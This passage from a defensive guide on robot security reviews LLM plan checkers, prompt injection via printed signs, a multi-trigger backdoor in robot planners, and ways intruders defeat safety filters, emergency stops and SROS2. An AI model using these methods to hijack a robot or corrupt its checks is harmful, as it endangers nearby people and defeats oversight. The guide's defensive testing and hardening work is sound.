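| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

With these three models, PROTEA detected about as many harmful plans as a single reading did, but raised more false alarms. The judge treated actions such as walking towards a rubbish bin or turning on a second light as suspicious. PROTEA did help three other models that had done poorly with a single reading. Two of them had caught only about half of the harmful plans that way. Popular Science quotes Shiqi Zhang, one of the researchers, as calling the checker "reasonably accurate", which is a fair description of its detection but overstates how well it avoids false alarms.

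The paper doesn't give the number an owner most needs, which is how often the checker would stop a harmless plan. It follows from the other figures if the mix of plans in the test is known:

false alarms per harmless plan = detection rate × (1 − share of alarms correct) ÷ share of alarms correct × (harmful plans ÷ harmless plans)

Assuming equal numbers of harmful and harmless plans, PROTEA would stop 22% of harmless plans with GPT-4o-mini, 28% with GPT-OSS-120B and 43% with Grok-3-mini. The single reading would stop 10%, 3% and 7%. If the test contained more harmful than harmless plans, all six figures would be higher.

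For a robot that makes 100 harmless plans a day, a 22% false alarm rate means 22 unnecessary stops. Staff would soon approve every flagged plan without looking, including the one real attack of the year. Checking a plan also took PROTEA an average of about 25 seconds with GPT-4o-mini and more than three minutes with Grok-3-mini, which is a long wait for a simple request such as a cup of coffee.

On this evidence, if a robot writes its whole plan in advance, a strong model should read the plan once. PROTEA's step-by-step memory makes more sense for a planner that chooses each action as it goes, because there is no complete plan to read. All six models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may well make fewer mistakes of both kinds. An owner can test the maker's checker by running it on a few hundred plans from the robot's normal work and counting how many it stops.

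### Two defences from robotics laboratories

RoboGuard, from the University of Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon University, relies less on a language model's judgment. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes its two stages. First, a trusted language model, separate from the planner, applies general safety rules to the robot's surroundings. For example, it might turn "Don't block emergency exits" into a ban on stopping in front of a particular door. It writes these constraints in temporal logic, a mathematical language for stating what must always or never happen. Software then compares the plan with the constraints and removes whatever violates them.

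Logical constraints are attractive because nobody can change their conclusions through persuasion. But someone has to write good general rules, and Altaweel and colleagues object that such rules require expert knowledge and usually don't transfer well to new settings. Writing them is manageable for a warehouse with a dozen known hazards, but much harder for a home, where few people would think to write a rule about medication in cardboard boxes.

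Google DeepMind relies partly on a robot's own models to stop it when a person comes near. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system" and that the company hasn't tested its models on every make of robot. Buyers should take that warning literally because the feature, though it may well prevent accidents, depends on a model reading a camera image, which an attacker would try to corrupt.

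### What these tests miss

Attacks that work in simulation can also work on real machines. The best comparison of the two comes from CHAI, an attack that uses printed signs, by researchers at UC Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University. In a simulated emergency landing, a sign made a drone choose a crowded roof over an empty one 68.1% of the time, according to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*. In a more realistic simulation, the rate was 92%. DCOD's *Pirater une voiture autonome par injection de prompt visuel* (2026) puts the success rate on physical robots at over 87%. The tasks differed, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that signs stop working outside the simulator.

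The results for MuTRAP and PROTEA concern written plans. The physical robots served only as demonstrations, and nobody has published comparable rates on hardware. A real robot might drop the knife, so the attack could succeed less often than it did in the test. The checker could also do worse, because in the test it received an accurate list of every object in the room, while a real robot has to build that list from its cameras.

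Testers also tend to try attacks they already know, whereas a determined attacker will study the defence and adapt. In CHAI, models often ignored a plain sign, but the researchers used software to search for better wording, colours and placement until the sign worked. The optimised signs also worked in rain, in Chinese and in a mixture of English and Spanish, so a filter that looks for English command words would miss some of them. MuTRAP spreads its backdoor over several triggers partly because existing detectors look for a single strong one. A robot that passes a test with handwritten signs has therefore resisted only the easiest version of the attack. The tester should know how the defence works and have time to try to beat it.

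The number of attempts also matters. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) tested prompt injection through the sensors of a ROS 2 robot and ran every variant 100 times. That is a sensible minimum. An attack that fails 100 times in a row could still have a true success rate of about 3%, and an attacker who puts a sign on the wall of a busy corridor gets hundreds of tries a day.

A checker can share the planner's weaknesses, and this is the hardest gap to close. If an altered image makes the planner mistake a doll for an apple, the planner will write "cut the apple", and a checker that relies on the same image will approve it. PROTEA and RoboGuard both depend on a trustworthy judging model and an accurate description of the room. If a robot maker uses the same model for planning and checking, an attacker who compromises it can control both the plan and its approval.

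The owner should ask for a checker that runs on a different model from a different supplier and uses at least one sensor the planner doesn't. The checker should receive the plan without the raw speech and text that the planner received, so that an instruction on a poster can't reach both. Even a good plan checker is of little use with a vision-language-action model, because the model outputs a stream of joint targets with no written plan. The remaining protection in that case is a safety filter.

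Many of these models run on a server, where the supplier can replace them without changing the robot's firmware. A test result applies only to the version tested, so the purchase contract should require the supplier to give notice before changing the model.

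## Checking that the robot still stops safely under attack

Even if a plan checker approves a hostile plan, the robot's safety functions may slow or stop the robot before it hurts anyone. Engineers usually design these functions for accidents, such as a broken sensor or a worker who steps in front of the robot. An owner also needs to know whether the safety functions work when someone tries to defeat them.

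### Random faults and chosen faults

Safety engineers rate a protective system by how rarely it fails dangerously by chance. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a Siemens study, gives the example of an industrial emergency stop with 7.35 dangerous failures per billion hours. On average, one unit would run for about 15,500 years before failing that way. The rate is low partly because either of two switches can cut the power, and both are unlikely to break at the same time.

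The figure is of little use for judging attacks, because attackers can choose which parts fail. If one program controls both switches, an intruder can disable both by changing that program.

Error checks have a similar weakness. Ding and colleagues sent stop messages over PROFIsafe, an industrial protocol that adds a sequence number, a time limit and a checksum to each message. A checksum is a short number calculated from the message's contents, which lets the receiver detect damage from interference. It doesn't prove who sent the message, because someone who can forge a message can usually calculate a matching checksum.

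The stop service on Boston Dynamics' robot dog Spot works on the same principle. According to Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, the robot sends a number and the operator's device has to return a matching one. The rule for calculating the reply is published and very simple, so a correct reply shows only that the connection works. The robot has to establish the sender's identity in some other way.

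*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* calls a loss of integrity a safety hazard when it is accidental and a security threat when it is intentional. The standards body IEC (2023) warns in its specification TS 63074 that attacks can stop a machine's safety controls from keeping it safe. A buyer should therefore treat a safety rating as evidence about breakdowns and ask for separate evidence about attacks.

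### How a safety filter works

A safety filter sits between the program that requests movements and the motors. It passes safe requests unchanged and replaces each unsafe one with the closest permitted command. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that the filter can work with any kind of controller, which makes it attractive for AI models that nobody can fully check.

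Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, give the mathematics. For a common type called a control barrier function, the filter chooses the command u that minimises

(u − requested command)²

subject to

rate of change of φ ≤ −λφ

Here φ measures danger. For collision avoidance, φ can be d_min − d, where d is the distance to the nearest obstacle and d_min is the smallest distance allowed. While the robot is farther than d_min from every obstacle, φ is negative and may rise, but the limit on how fast it may rise tightens as φ approaches zero. The setting λ determines that limit.

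Suppose a robot moves straight towards a person who is standing still. The distance shrinks at the robot's speed, so φ rises at that speed, and the rule becomes:

speed ≤ λ(d − d_min)

With λ = 2 per second, a distance of 1.0 metre and a minimum of 0.5 metres, the limit is 1.0 metre per second. If the planner requests 1.5 metres per second, the filter cuts it to 1.0. The limit falls as the robot gets closer and reaches zero half a metre from the person.

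An intruder can get the original request through by changing any one of the three numbers:

| What the intruder changes | Calculation | Speed limit | Is 1.5 m/s allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 × (1.0 − 0.5) | 1.0 m/s | No |
| d_min, from 0.5 to 0.1 m | 2 × (1.0 − 0.1) | 1.8 m/s | Yes |
| λ, from 2 to 3 per second | 3 × (1.0 − 0.5) | 1.5 m/s | Yes |
| The reported distance, from 1.0 to 1.25 m | 2 × (1.25 − 0.5) | 1.5 m/s | Yes |

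In all these cases the filter calculates correctly and so raises no alarm. An error of 25 centimetres in the distance is enough, and an intruder who can publish false sensor data could introduce a much larger one. An intruder who can send commands directly to the motors can bypass the filter.

The filter's inputs may also come from outside the robot. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) compares recent filters. One, running on a Unitree G1, got obstacle positions from an Apple Vision Pro headset. Another was designed for surroundings whose shape was already known. The study's own filter uses a camera on the robot but lets the operator select an object for it to ignore, because the robot has to touch the switch it operates. These choices are sensible for research, but in a workplace the headset and the target selection would both need protection, since an attacker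 who controlled either might be able to hide an obstacle from the filter.

### Ordinary tasks that defeat the filter

Bao and colleagues showed in October 2026 that an attacker may not need to change any of the numbers. In their example, a hospital robot is delivering medicine when a visitor asks it to fetch a glass of water. The robot adds the errand to its schedule and then resumes the delivery from a different position, where its filter may be unable to prevent a collision.

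The researchers looked for extra tasks of this kind. They counted an attack only if the robot could complete the original task without the extra one and could complete the extra task, but hit something or got stuck when it returned to the original task. They found at least one attack for each of seven safety filters in simulation, and reproduced one per filter on a real G1, using only its upper body and a stationary obstacle.

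The filters failed for two reasons. Sometimes the correction was too weak. In one test, the extra task made the arm approach the obstacle so fast that the filter reacted but couldn't turn it in time. In other cases, the filter required a stronger correction than the robot could physically make, so no permitted command existed. Strengthening the filter is therefore not a reliable fix. In the arm test, doing this stopped the attack at first, but the attack worked again at higher settings.

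Both problems are worse because these filters calculate only the next command. A filter can avoid one obstacle by moving the arm into a position from which it can't avoid another.

Some of the paper's numbers are carelessly reported. According to the abstract, the researchers' search tool found three times as many attacks as a simpler method that picked the extra tasks at random, but the results give 3,277 attacks against 1,760, which is 1.86 times as many. The text refers to 35 scenarios and the results table to 40, and the table's percentages fit only 40. The paper also gives the robot's closest distances to the obstacle in the original tasks as 0.02 to 0.27 centimetres. If those units are right, the robot came within 3 millimetres of a collision before anyone attacked it, which would make the attacks less impressive. The distances would be more plausible in metres.

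None of this undermines the main finding. The weaker search result may even be the more worrying one for an owner. In that test, 35% of the randomly chosen tasks also made the robot fail, so an innocent user could cause the same accident. But the researchers deliberately chose scenarios they knew were vulnerable, and they say they don't know how common such scenarios are. They also assumed the attacker knew the filter's settings, the positions of the obstacles and the robot's next task. Robot makers had not yet built these filters into their default configurations.

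Changliu Liu, one of the study's researchers, helped develop at least three of the seven filters, so the criticism does not come from a rival.

A filter can pass a test on each task alone and still fail when two of those tasks run in a row, so testers should try sequences of tasks. The filter should not be the last safeguard between the robot and a person. Owners can also follow the researchers' simplest suggestion and stop the robot from accepting new tasks in the middle of a scheduled job. This makes the robot less flexible, but it makes it much harder for an attacker to choose the position from which a job starts.

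A more ambitious remedy is a filter that also checks whether the robot can stay safe after reaching its goal. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) tested one on a Unitree Go2 robot dog that had to jump a 25-centimetre gap. A filter that checked only whether the dog could reach the far side often let it fall on landing. The new filter succeeded significantly more often over 1,000 simulated attempts. The test didn't include an attacker, so it doesn't show how well the filter would work against one.

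### Why cutting the power can be dangerous

When a filter fails, people expect to be able to press an emergency stop button. Cutting the power normally brings a fixed industrial arm to a harmless standstill, but it makes a walking robot fall over. A walking robot's safe state is standing still, which requires power and working balance software. Standards such as ISO 10218 are based on the assumption that stopping makes a robot safe, and Ding and colleagues call this mismatch the "fail-passive gap".

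The fall can be more dangerous than the movement it interrupts. The *Unitree G1 User Manual* from MYBOTSHOP, the robot's German distributor, gives the G1's weight as about 35 kg and its top speed as 2 metres per second. At that speed it has about 70 joules of kinetic energy. A fall that lowers its centre of mass by half a metre releases about 170 joules.

Makers design emergency stops in different ways. Pressing buttons on the G1's remote control puts the robot into a damping mode, in which its joints resist movement and it slowly falls to the ground. Spot can cut power at once, or it can stop and sit down first. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* warns that an abrupt cut makes the robot drop, and recommends sitting down first where possible. UBTECH gives its humanoid two stops. A command from the remote control stiffens the joints, and if that doesn't work, a button on the robot's back cuts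 the power. Trying the remote control first makes sense, but using the button requires someone to reach behind a robot that is out of control.

#### How well controlled stops work

Ding and colleagues built a stop system from certified industrial parts for a G1 robot and tested it while the robot was moving small cubes. They cut the robot's communications in four ways, three times each, and it came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. This is encouraging, but 12 successes out of 12 are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 22%.

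For a larger test, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026, *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*) trained a stopping program for the G1 and started it from 179,650 simulated positions taken from recordings of human movement. It brought the robot to a stable stand from 96.4% of them. Stopping became much less reliable somewhere between 2 and 3 metres per second.

Their system also estimates whether a stop will succeed, and lets the robot fall with damped joints if the stop will probably fail. It approved a stop in 3.89% of the cases where the robot couldn't stop, and 99.78% of its approvals were correct. If both figures describe the same set of starts, the system would also have made the robot fall in about a third of the cases where it could have stayed upright, which is a lot for a robot working near people.

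The success rate also depends on when someone presses the button. Long and colleagues triggered stops near the riskiest moment of each of 59 simulated movements, including dancing and fighting, and repeated each test ten times. At least one stop failed in 14 movements, and every stop failed in the three that the system rated most dangerous. An attacker who can trigger the stop could choose such a moment. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) describes a robot with an emergency stop that anyone on its internal Wi-Fi could operate.

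One way to reduce this risk is to keep the robot out of positions where it can't stop safely. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor and tested it on a real G1. It estimates the chance of a safe stop throughout a task and stops the robot early if that chance falls too low. The monitor covers one known task in one known environment, so a tester would have to check it again for each new job. An intruder who controls the computer running the monitor can also switch it off.

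### Limits that don't depend on the main computer

Cutting power to a legged robot stops it even if an attacker controls its software, but the robot falls. A controlled stop keeps it upright but relies on that software. In the Siemens test, the chain of certified parts ended by sending a stop message to a program on the G1's own computer, which then signaled the balance software to halt. Ding and colleagues point out that this computer is not safety-rated. An intruder with root access to it could presumably ignore the message.

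#### A separate safety controller

The best compromise is for a separate controller to request a controlled stop, start its own timer, and cut the power when the time is up, whether or not the robot has stopped. This gives a working robot time to stop safely but keeps a hacked one powered only briefly. If the timer allows 1.5 seconds, slightly more than the slowest stop in the Siemens test, a hacked G1 at top speed could still travel 3 metres in that time.

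Agility Robotics, the American maker of the humanoid Digit, reached a similar design after an earlier one failed. According to its *Built for the Real World*, the company first put the safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell when communication between the two had problems. The company then put a safety controller inside the robot and added a Category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered while the robot slows down, then cuts the power. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the controller meets performance level d, the second-highest of five reliability grades, and that Digit also has an emergency-stop button.

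Even so, every Digit that Agility has deployed works behind physical barriers. The company would gain a lot by removing them, so their continued use is good evidence that the technology is still far from ready to work without them.

Digit's next version will use a computer from NVIDIA to detect people. NVIDIA advertises AI processing and safety "in one single platform". This could make detection much better, but buyers should ask what the AI and safety functions share. If the same administrator login or update can change both, an attacker may be able to defeat both together. Separate safety controllers can also be attacked. In 2017, investigators found malware called Triton in the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The owner should make sure that nobody can reprogram the safety controller from the robot's main computer or over the office network.

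#### Limits in the motor drives

A motor drive can enforce a fixed speed or torque limit whatever the main computer commands. This would help against an intruder who tampers with the stiffness setting Kp. For example, raising Kp tenfold on a G1 knee would turn a command for 60 newton-metres into one for 600.

The motor can't deliver that much. MYBOTSHOP lists a maximum of 90 newton-metres for the standard G1's knee and 120 for the EDU version. But the physical maximum is still enough to hurt someone. If the lower leg is about 30 centimetres long, 120 newton-metres pushes with 400 newtons at the ankle, which is more than the robot's weight. The maker can't set the limit much lower, because the robot needs strong knees to stand and walk.

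The arms are more promising. They carry only 2 or 3 kg, so a tight limit there would make the robot only slightly less useful, and they are probably what a nearby worker is most likely to touch. The main computer must not be able to change the limit, or an intruder will raise it.

#### A wired emergency stop

A stop button wired to the motor drives or the power supply works without Wi-Fi, a login or the main computer. It can cut the power or stop the robot in another way. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop and Recovery Procedures* describes a button on the company's four-legged robot that makes the joints resist movement and ignore all torque and position commands. The robot may still sink to the ground, but with some control over its speed. This is a good design for a legged robot, provided the button acts directly on the drives rather than just sending a request to the main computer.

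Some emergency stops exist only in software. Boston Dynamics describes Spot's stop service as "software-implemented", and since version 3.3 the robot can operate without it. A buyer should check which stops are active on the robot as delivered, and trace the wire from each stop button.

#### Distance

People also need to stay far enough away that the robot can stop before they reach it. The usual formula for this distance, from the standard ISO 13855, multiplies a person's approach speed by the time the machine takes to stop, then adds a small allowance for reaching past the sensor. Ding and colleagues estimate a worst-case stopping time of about 1.1 seconds for their G1. At the standard walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a person would cover 1.8 metres in that time, which is more than the width of the 3-by-1.5-metre test cell.

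That calculation leaves out the robot's own movement towards the person, which Ding and colleagues limited by setting its speed and route. An intruder could remove those limits. If the robot also approaches at 2 metres per second, the distance rises to about 4 metres, and a robot that doesn't respond to the stop message needs more. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* gives a stopping distance of up to about 1 metre on flat ground and possibly more on slopes, but an owner planning for attacks should measure it at the highest speed the robot can physically reach. If the site doesn't have that much space, it needs a barrier.

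### The acceptance test

*Physical AI* (2026) uses the term "intervention authority" for who or what can change, reject or replace a robot's action. The acceptance test checks who or what still has that authority when an attacker controls the main computer.

The maker, or a tester with the maker's help, installs a test program with root access that ignores every stop request and keeps sending movement commands. The robot stays inside a barrier with nobody near it. A legged robot is also tethered to an overhead frame, with enough slack that its legs carry its weight. The tester starts with slow movements and then tests each limit.

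| Limit | What the tester does | The limit holds if |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Presses each button while the program keeps requesting movement | The drives stop obeying within the time the maker promises |
| Lost contact | Disconnects the safety controller from the main computer, and then from the operator | The robot stops, or loses power when an independent timer runs out |
| Speed and force | Requests more than the maximum, and measures speed and force at the hands and feet | The measured values stay below the maximum |
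| Detecting people | Reports an empty room to the main computer while a padded dummy stands in the robot's path | A separate sensor stops the robot before it reaches the dummy |
| Settings | Tries to change the safety limits from the main computer | The change requires a physical key, or a login that the main computer doesn't hold |
| Restart | Reboots the main computer after a stop | The robot stays still until a person resets it by hand |

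The tester should repeat each stop many times and from different positions, including mid-step, when a biped has only one foot on the ground. Ding and colleagues explain that a robot in that position usually has to finish the step before it can stand still, so a test that always starts from standing will underestimate the stopping time.

The owner should plan the workplace around only the limits that held during the test. A safety filter on the main computer won't be one of them, even if it performs well in normal use. If only the emergency stop held, someone must always be close enough to press it in time when people work near the robot, which is unrealistic for a fast robot or a night shift. If no limit held, the robot should work behind a barrier it can't climb or knock over, with a gate that cuts the robot's power when opened. The robot may fall when it loses power, but the barrier will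 contain it.

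## Hardening the robot's computers, messages and updates

A barrier limits the harm a hijacked robot can do, but most of the flaws that give attackers access are in software that only the manufacturer can change. A manufacturer with limited time should start with the measures that close the most routes of attack.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found 38 flaws in a lawnmower, an exoskeleton and a window cleaner, and these suggest a rough order for the measures. The table matches each flaw to the measure that would most directly have prevented it. Some flaws fit more than one measure, so the matching is a judgement.

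| Measure | Flaws prevented, out of 38 |
|---|---|
| Authenticate every Bluetooth connection and command | 8 |
| Give each robot its own key, and leave no shared or default passwords in robots, apps or servers | 7 |
| Check ownership before answering any cloud request | 3 |
| Sign updates | 3 |
| Remove debug services | 3 |
| Encrypt traffic to the cloud | 2 |
| Replace outdated components | 2 |
| Check incoming data | 2 |
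| Limit each program's privileges | 1 |
| Secure boot | 0 |

The other seven include two data-protection failures and a database that Hookii left open to the internet.

The order changes if the maker counts exposed robots instead of flaws. A Bluetooth flaw usually exposes one robot to someone nearby, while one shared login exposed all 267 connected lawnmowers. A maker with many robots online should therefore begin with unique keys and ownership checks. Secure boot is meant to prevent an intruder from staying on a robot for long, and it scores zero partly because the researchers didn't test whether an intruder could.

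### Keys, logins and privileges

To authenticate Bluetooth commands, the phone and the robot agree on a secret key during setup, while someone presses a button on the robot. The phone then uses the key to calculate a code from each command and a counter, and sends the code with the command. The robot repeats the calculation and ignores the command if the codes differ. Without the counter, an attacker could record a valid command and send it again. HOBOT's window cleaner had neither protection. Anyone could calculate the check byte on its commands, and it obeyed identical commands repeatedly.

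A security chip should create the key that identifies a robot to the cloud, and use it without revealing it. An intruder with root access could still misuse the key while in control of the robot, but couldn't copy it to another machine. Apps should protect secrets too. Hypershell's app exposed the password to a support mailbox with an estimated 3,300 emails. That password should never have left the company's servers.

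An ownership check costs only a database lookup for each request. The cloud service should make it even for requests that only read data.

Limiting privileges would have prevented only one of the 38 flaws, but excess privileges make other flaws worse. Shark's vacuums ran cloud commands with root access, so a mistake in the cloud exposed the whole machine. The program that communicates with the cloud should run under an account that can't change the motion controller or the safety settings.

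Checking incoming data would have prevented root access in both Bluetooth attacks on Unitree's robots. A maker can also avoid many memory errors by using Rust, a programming language designed to prevent them. Surve and colleagues cite a team that rewrote vision and state-estimation software for a NAO-type humanoid in Rust. The Rust version used about 6% more processor time. Rust would not have stopped UniPwn, though, because a program in any language can pass unchecked Wi-Fi details to a system command.

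Debug services are the easiest to fix, since the maker only has to leave them out of the version it sells. Engineers like to keep them for repairs, so a reasonable compromise is a repair tool that works only with a signed permission for one robot, valid for a day.

### Signed updates and secure boot

To sign an update, the maker calculates a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and signs it with a private key. The robot holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. The robot calculates the hash again and installs the update only if the signature matches it.

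Hypershell's exoskeleton checked updates only with a 16-bit checksum, which an attacker can recalculate after changing the file. HOBOT's window cleaner accepted test data through its update service without checking a signature, although the testers did not install harmful firmware.

The robot should also refuse updates older than its current version. Otherwise an attacker could install a genuine old update with a known flaw. Signing adds little to an update's size. Surve and colleagues describe a scheme, based on a security chip, that adds only kilobytes.

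The private key then becomes a target, because a thief could use it to sign updates for every robot. The maker should keep it in dedicated hardware, require two people to approve each signature, and have a tested way to replace it.

Secure boot checks the software's signatures every time the robot starts, so it can detect changes an intruder made after the signature check at installation. Permanent code in the processor verifies the first program, which verifies the next, and so on up to the operating system. If a check fails, the robot doesn't start normally. Surve and colleagues describe an attack on an industrial robot's handheld controller that secure boot could have stopped. The controller loaded unsigned software, so researchers could install a malicious version that survived a restart and showed the operator a false robot state.

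Nvidia's Jetson computers, including the one in the G1 EDU, support secure boot, but the robot's maker has to turn it on. Even then, secure boot doesn't stop an intruder who breaks in after the robot has started. It can also prevent universities from installing their own software, unless the maker lets owners add their own key.

### Following a message through SROS2

The robot's own programs also need protection from one another. SROS2 is a set of tools that turns on the security features in DDS and creates the files they need. Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues (2022), in *SROS2*, describe the main parts:

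- An identity certificate ties a program's name to its public key. A certificate authority, which the maker or owner runs, signs it.
- A permission file lists the topics on which the program may publish or listen. The authority signs this too, so the program can't edit it.
- Encryption keys protect the messages themselves.

Suppose the planner tells the locomotion controller to walk forward at 0.5 metres per second. The message travels as follows:

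1. When the two programs start, they exchange three handshake messages. Kim, Smereka and colleagues (2018), in *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2*, describe how these carry certificates, random numbers and the material for a shared secret. Each program checks the other's certificate.
2. Each program checks the other's permission file. The planner needs permission to publish walking commands, and the controller needs permission to receive them.
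3. The planner publishes the command. ROS 2 converts it into bytes and passes them to DDS, as Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware*.
4. DDS encrypts the bytes with AES-GCM, a standard method that also produces an authentication code.
5. DDS on the controller's side checks the code. If it matches, DDS decrypts the command and ROS 2 delivers it. If someone changed the message on the way, the code doesn't match and the controller never receives it.

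An outsider on the network can't read the command or forge one. But the protection starts only at step 4. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) shows that an intruder on the sender's computer can alter a message before DDS encrypts it, and the receiver will accept it as genuine.

Programs that share a process also share permissions. If the chat program runs in the same process as the planner, it can send walking commands too, so the maker has to decide early which programs to run in separate processes.

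SROS2 can draft permission files by observing a running robot, but it misses brief exchanges. Engineers then have to run the robot with the draft, see which messages DDS refuses, and add permissions until everything works. Sabouri notes that this work often leads teams to leave security off. The robot's maker can do it once for all its customers, which is a good reason to sell robots with SROS2 already on.

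### What encryption costs in time

A control loop that runs 1,000 times a second has 1 millisecond per cycle to receive sensor readings, calculate motor commands and send them.

Kim and colleagues sent messages of 16 to 12,000 bytes between two computers, 1,000 times for each test, and measured the delay. Over a cable, SROS2 almost doubled the delay in some tests, and larger messages took longer. It also cut the amount of data the connection could carry by almost half. A virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts all traffic between two machines, was usually faster than SROS2, but it doesn't control which program may publish on which topic.

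These results are old. The team used an early version of ROS 2 in virtual machines, one of the computers was slow, and they didn't measure processor load. Still, the results support a cautious estimate. If a message takes 0.2 milliseconds without encryption and twice as long with it, encryption adds 0.4 milliseconds to a cycle with one message in and one out.

| Messages | Cycles per second | Time per cycle | Share taken by the extra 0.4 ms | Protection |
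|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 1 | 1,000 ms | 0.04% | Encrypt |
| Camera images | 30 | 33 ms | 1.2%, and more for large images | Encrypt |
| Walking commands | 50 | 20 ms | 2% | Encrypt |
| Joint targets | 500 | 2 ms | 20% | Encrypt if even the slowest message arrives in time |
| Balance loop | 1,000 | 1 ms | 40% | Isolate |

In the balance loop, the two messages would take 0.8 milliseconds and leave only 0.2 for the calculation. Occasional long delays are even more dangerous than the average delay. Surve and colleagues cite an experiment on a small humanoid, the ROBOTIS OP3, in which programs competing for the processor caused delays of microseconds. The robot's balance loop, which runs 1,000 times a second, missed its deadlines and the robot fell.

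A loop this fast is better off without ROS 2 messages. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) reports that small messages can take up to 50% longer with ROS 2 than with plain DDS, even without encryption. The maker can put the sensor reading, balance calculation and motor output in one program, so the data never crosses a network. If the motor drives need a cable, no other computer should connect to it. A single program can pass commands from the rest of the robot to the loop, and it should reject any that exceed fixed limits.

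Camera images are the main load on the processor. A colour camera that sends 30 uncompressed images a second at 640 by 480 pixels produces about 28 megabytes a second. If one processor core can encrypt a gigabyte a second, which is plausible for a chip with built-in encryption instructions, encrypting the images takes about 3% of the core's time. Each program that receives the images then uses about as much processor time to decrypt them.

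At the same speed, encrypting a 12,000-byte message would take 0.012 milliseconds, so the encryption itself probably didn't cause the doubled delay in 2018. The software around it or the slow computer may have caused it. A maker should measure the delay on its own robot before deciding that encryption is too slow.

Authenticating motor commands matters more than keeping them secret. DDS can authenticate a message without encrypting it, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that their tools made it difficult to configure authentication and encryption separately.

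### Flaws in the design of SROS2

SROS2 protects much better against outsiders than against a hacked robot that is already part of the system. *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes four flaws that such a robot could exploit.

| What a hacked robot can do | Cause | What has changed, or what the maker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Use an old permission file | SROS2 replaces the file but doesn't cancel the old one | ROS 2 added instructions for cancelling certificates by hand |
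| Keep permissions it has lost, by not restarting a program | DDS loads permissions only at the start | The owner can make every program leave and rejoin |
| See which programs exchange messages | The default settings sign some information without encrypting it | The maker can change the settings |
| Read other robots' permissions in its own file | Official examples put too much in each file | The maker can write a minimal file for each robot |

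In a simulated airport, a hacked cleaning robot kept its access to every area it had cleaned. It eventually gained control of the automatic doors and could shut them on other robots. In tests with three real robots, false position reports made the targeted robot crash into walls and other robots. When obstacle avoidance was on, the targeted robot stopped working instead.

SROS2 is still a serious obstacle to an attacker without a valid certificate. Deng and colleagues overstate their result when they say an attacker can "totally invalidate" its protection, because their attacker starts with full control of a robot that has a valid certificate.

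The change on cancelling certificates entered the development version of ROS 2 in July 2022, according to the team's website, *secure sros2*. Deng and colleagues wrote that year that a complete, automatic solution did not yet exist. They also argue that nobody can fully patch the first two flaws, because the owner can't constantly check every robot over an unreliable network. A maker can reduce the risk by issuing permission files that expire within days, which are less convenient than long-lived files but give a hacked robot less time to reuse them.

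Replacing DDS isn't an easy fix. Lee and colleagues report that ROS 2 has fully supported an alternative, Zenoh, since 2025, but Deng and colleagues trace the first three flaws to SROS2 rather than to DDS. A maker that switches would also have to set up and test the robot's security again.

*Network Reconnaissance and Vulnerability Excavation of Secure DDS Systems* (2019) found that version 1.1 of the DDS security standard sends permission lists unencrypted during the handshake. An eavesdropper can use these lists to work out how the robot's programs connect and which ones to disrupt, even if the robot's other messages are encrypted.

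Sources also disagree about replayed messages. *Robot Operating System 2* (2022) states that encryption stops outsiders from replaying data, but Surve and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis that found a way to replay old messages even with DDS security on. A replayed "walk forward" command could be dangerous at the wrong moment, so the controller should check each command's timestamp and discard late ones. According to Lee and colleagues, the DDS deadline setting only signals a missed deadline and doesn't enforce it, so that setting isn't enough.

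Kim and colleagues warned in 2018 that someone who recorded encrypted traffic and later stole a program's private key could decrypt the recordings. The 2022 SROS2 paper describes a mode that uses temporary keys, which should prevent this.

### Stolen keys

SROS2 trusts anyone with a valid key, so an attacker who steals one doesn't need to break the encryption. Sakib, Martinez and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Supply Chain Exploitation of Secure ROS 2 Systems* on a small self-driving car with SROS2 enabled. They altered a package containing the SROS2 tools so that when a developer used the tools to create keys, the package secretly sent copies to the attacker.

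Before the theft, the attacker's computer could not see any of the car's protected topics. After the theft, it could join as a trusted program and send false messages that made the car brake on a clear road, accelerate into a high-speed crash, and miss a stop sign.

The attacker in this test needed a developer to install the altered package and had a computer on the car's private network. The paper gives no success rates, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is. A simple patch to SROS2 would not solve the problem, because SROS2 worked as designed. The maker has to protect the computer that creates the keys, preferably by keeping it off the network and installing only software with a verified signature.

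The authority's key needs the most protection, since a thief could use it to create new identities. ROS's *Understanding the security keystore* shows that the standard tools create one key for both identities and permissions, with a certificate valid for ten years. Sakib and colleagues cite a flaw in this arrangement that lets programs sign their own permission files. A maker should therefore use separate authorities for identities and permissions, and keep both private keys off the robot.

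The receiving program can limit the damage from a stolen key by rejecting implausible messages, such as one reporting that a stop sign has suddenly moved five metres. A patient attacker could still send values that look normal.

### Other companies' software and AI models

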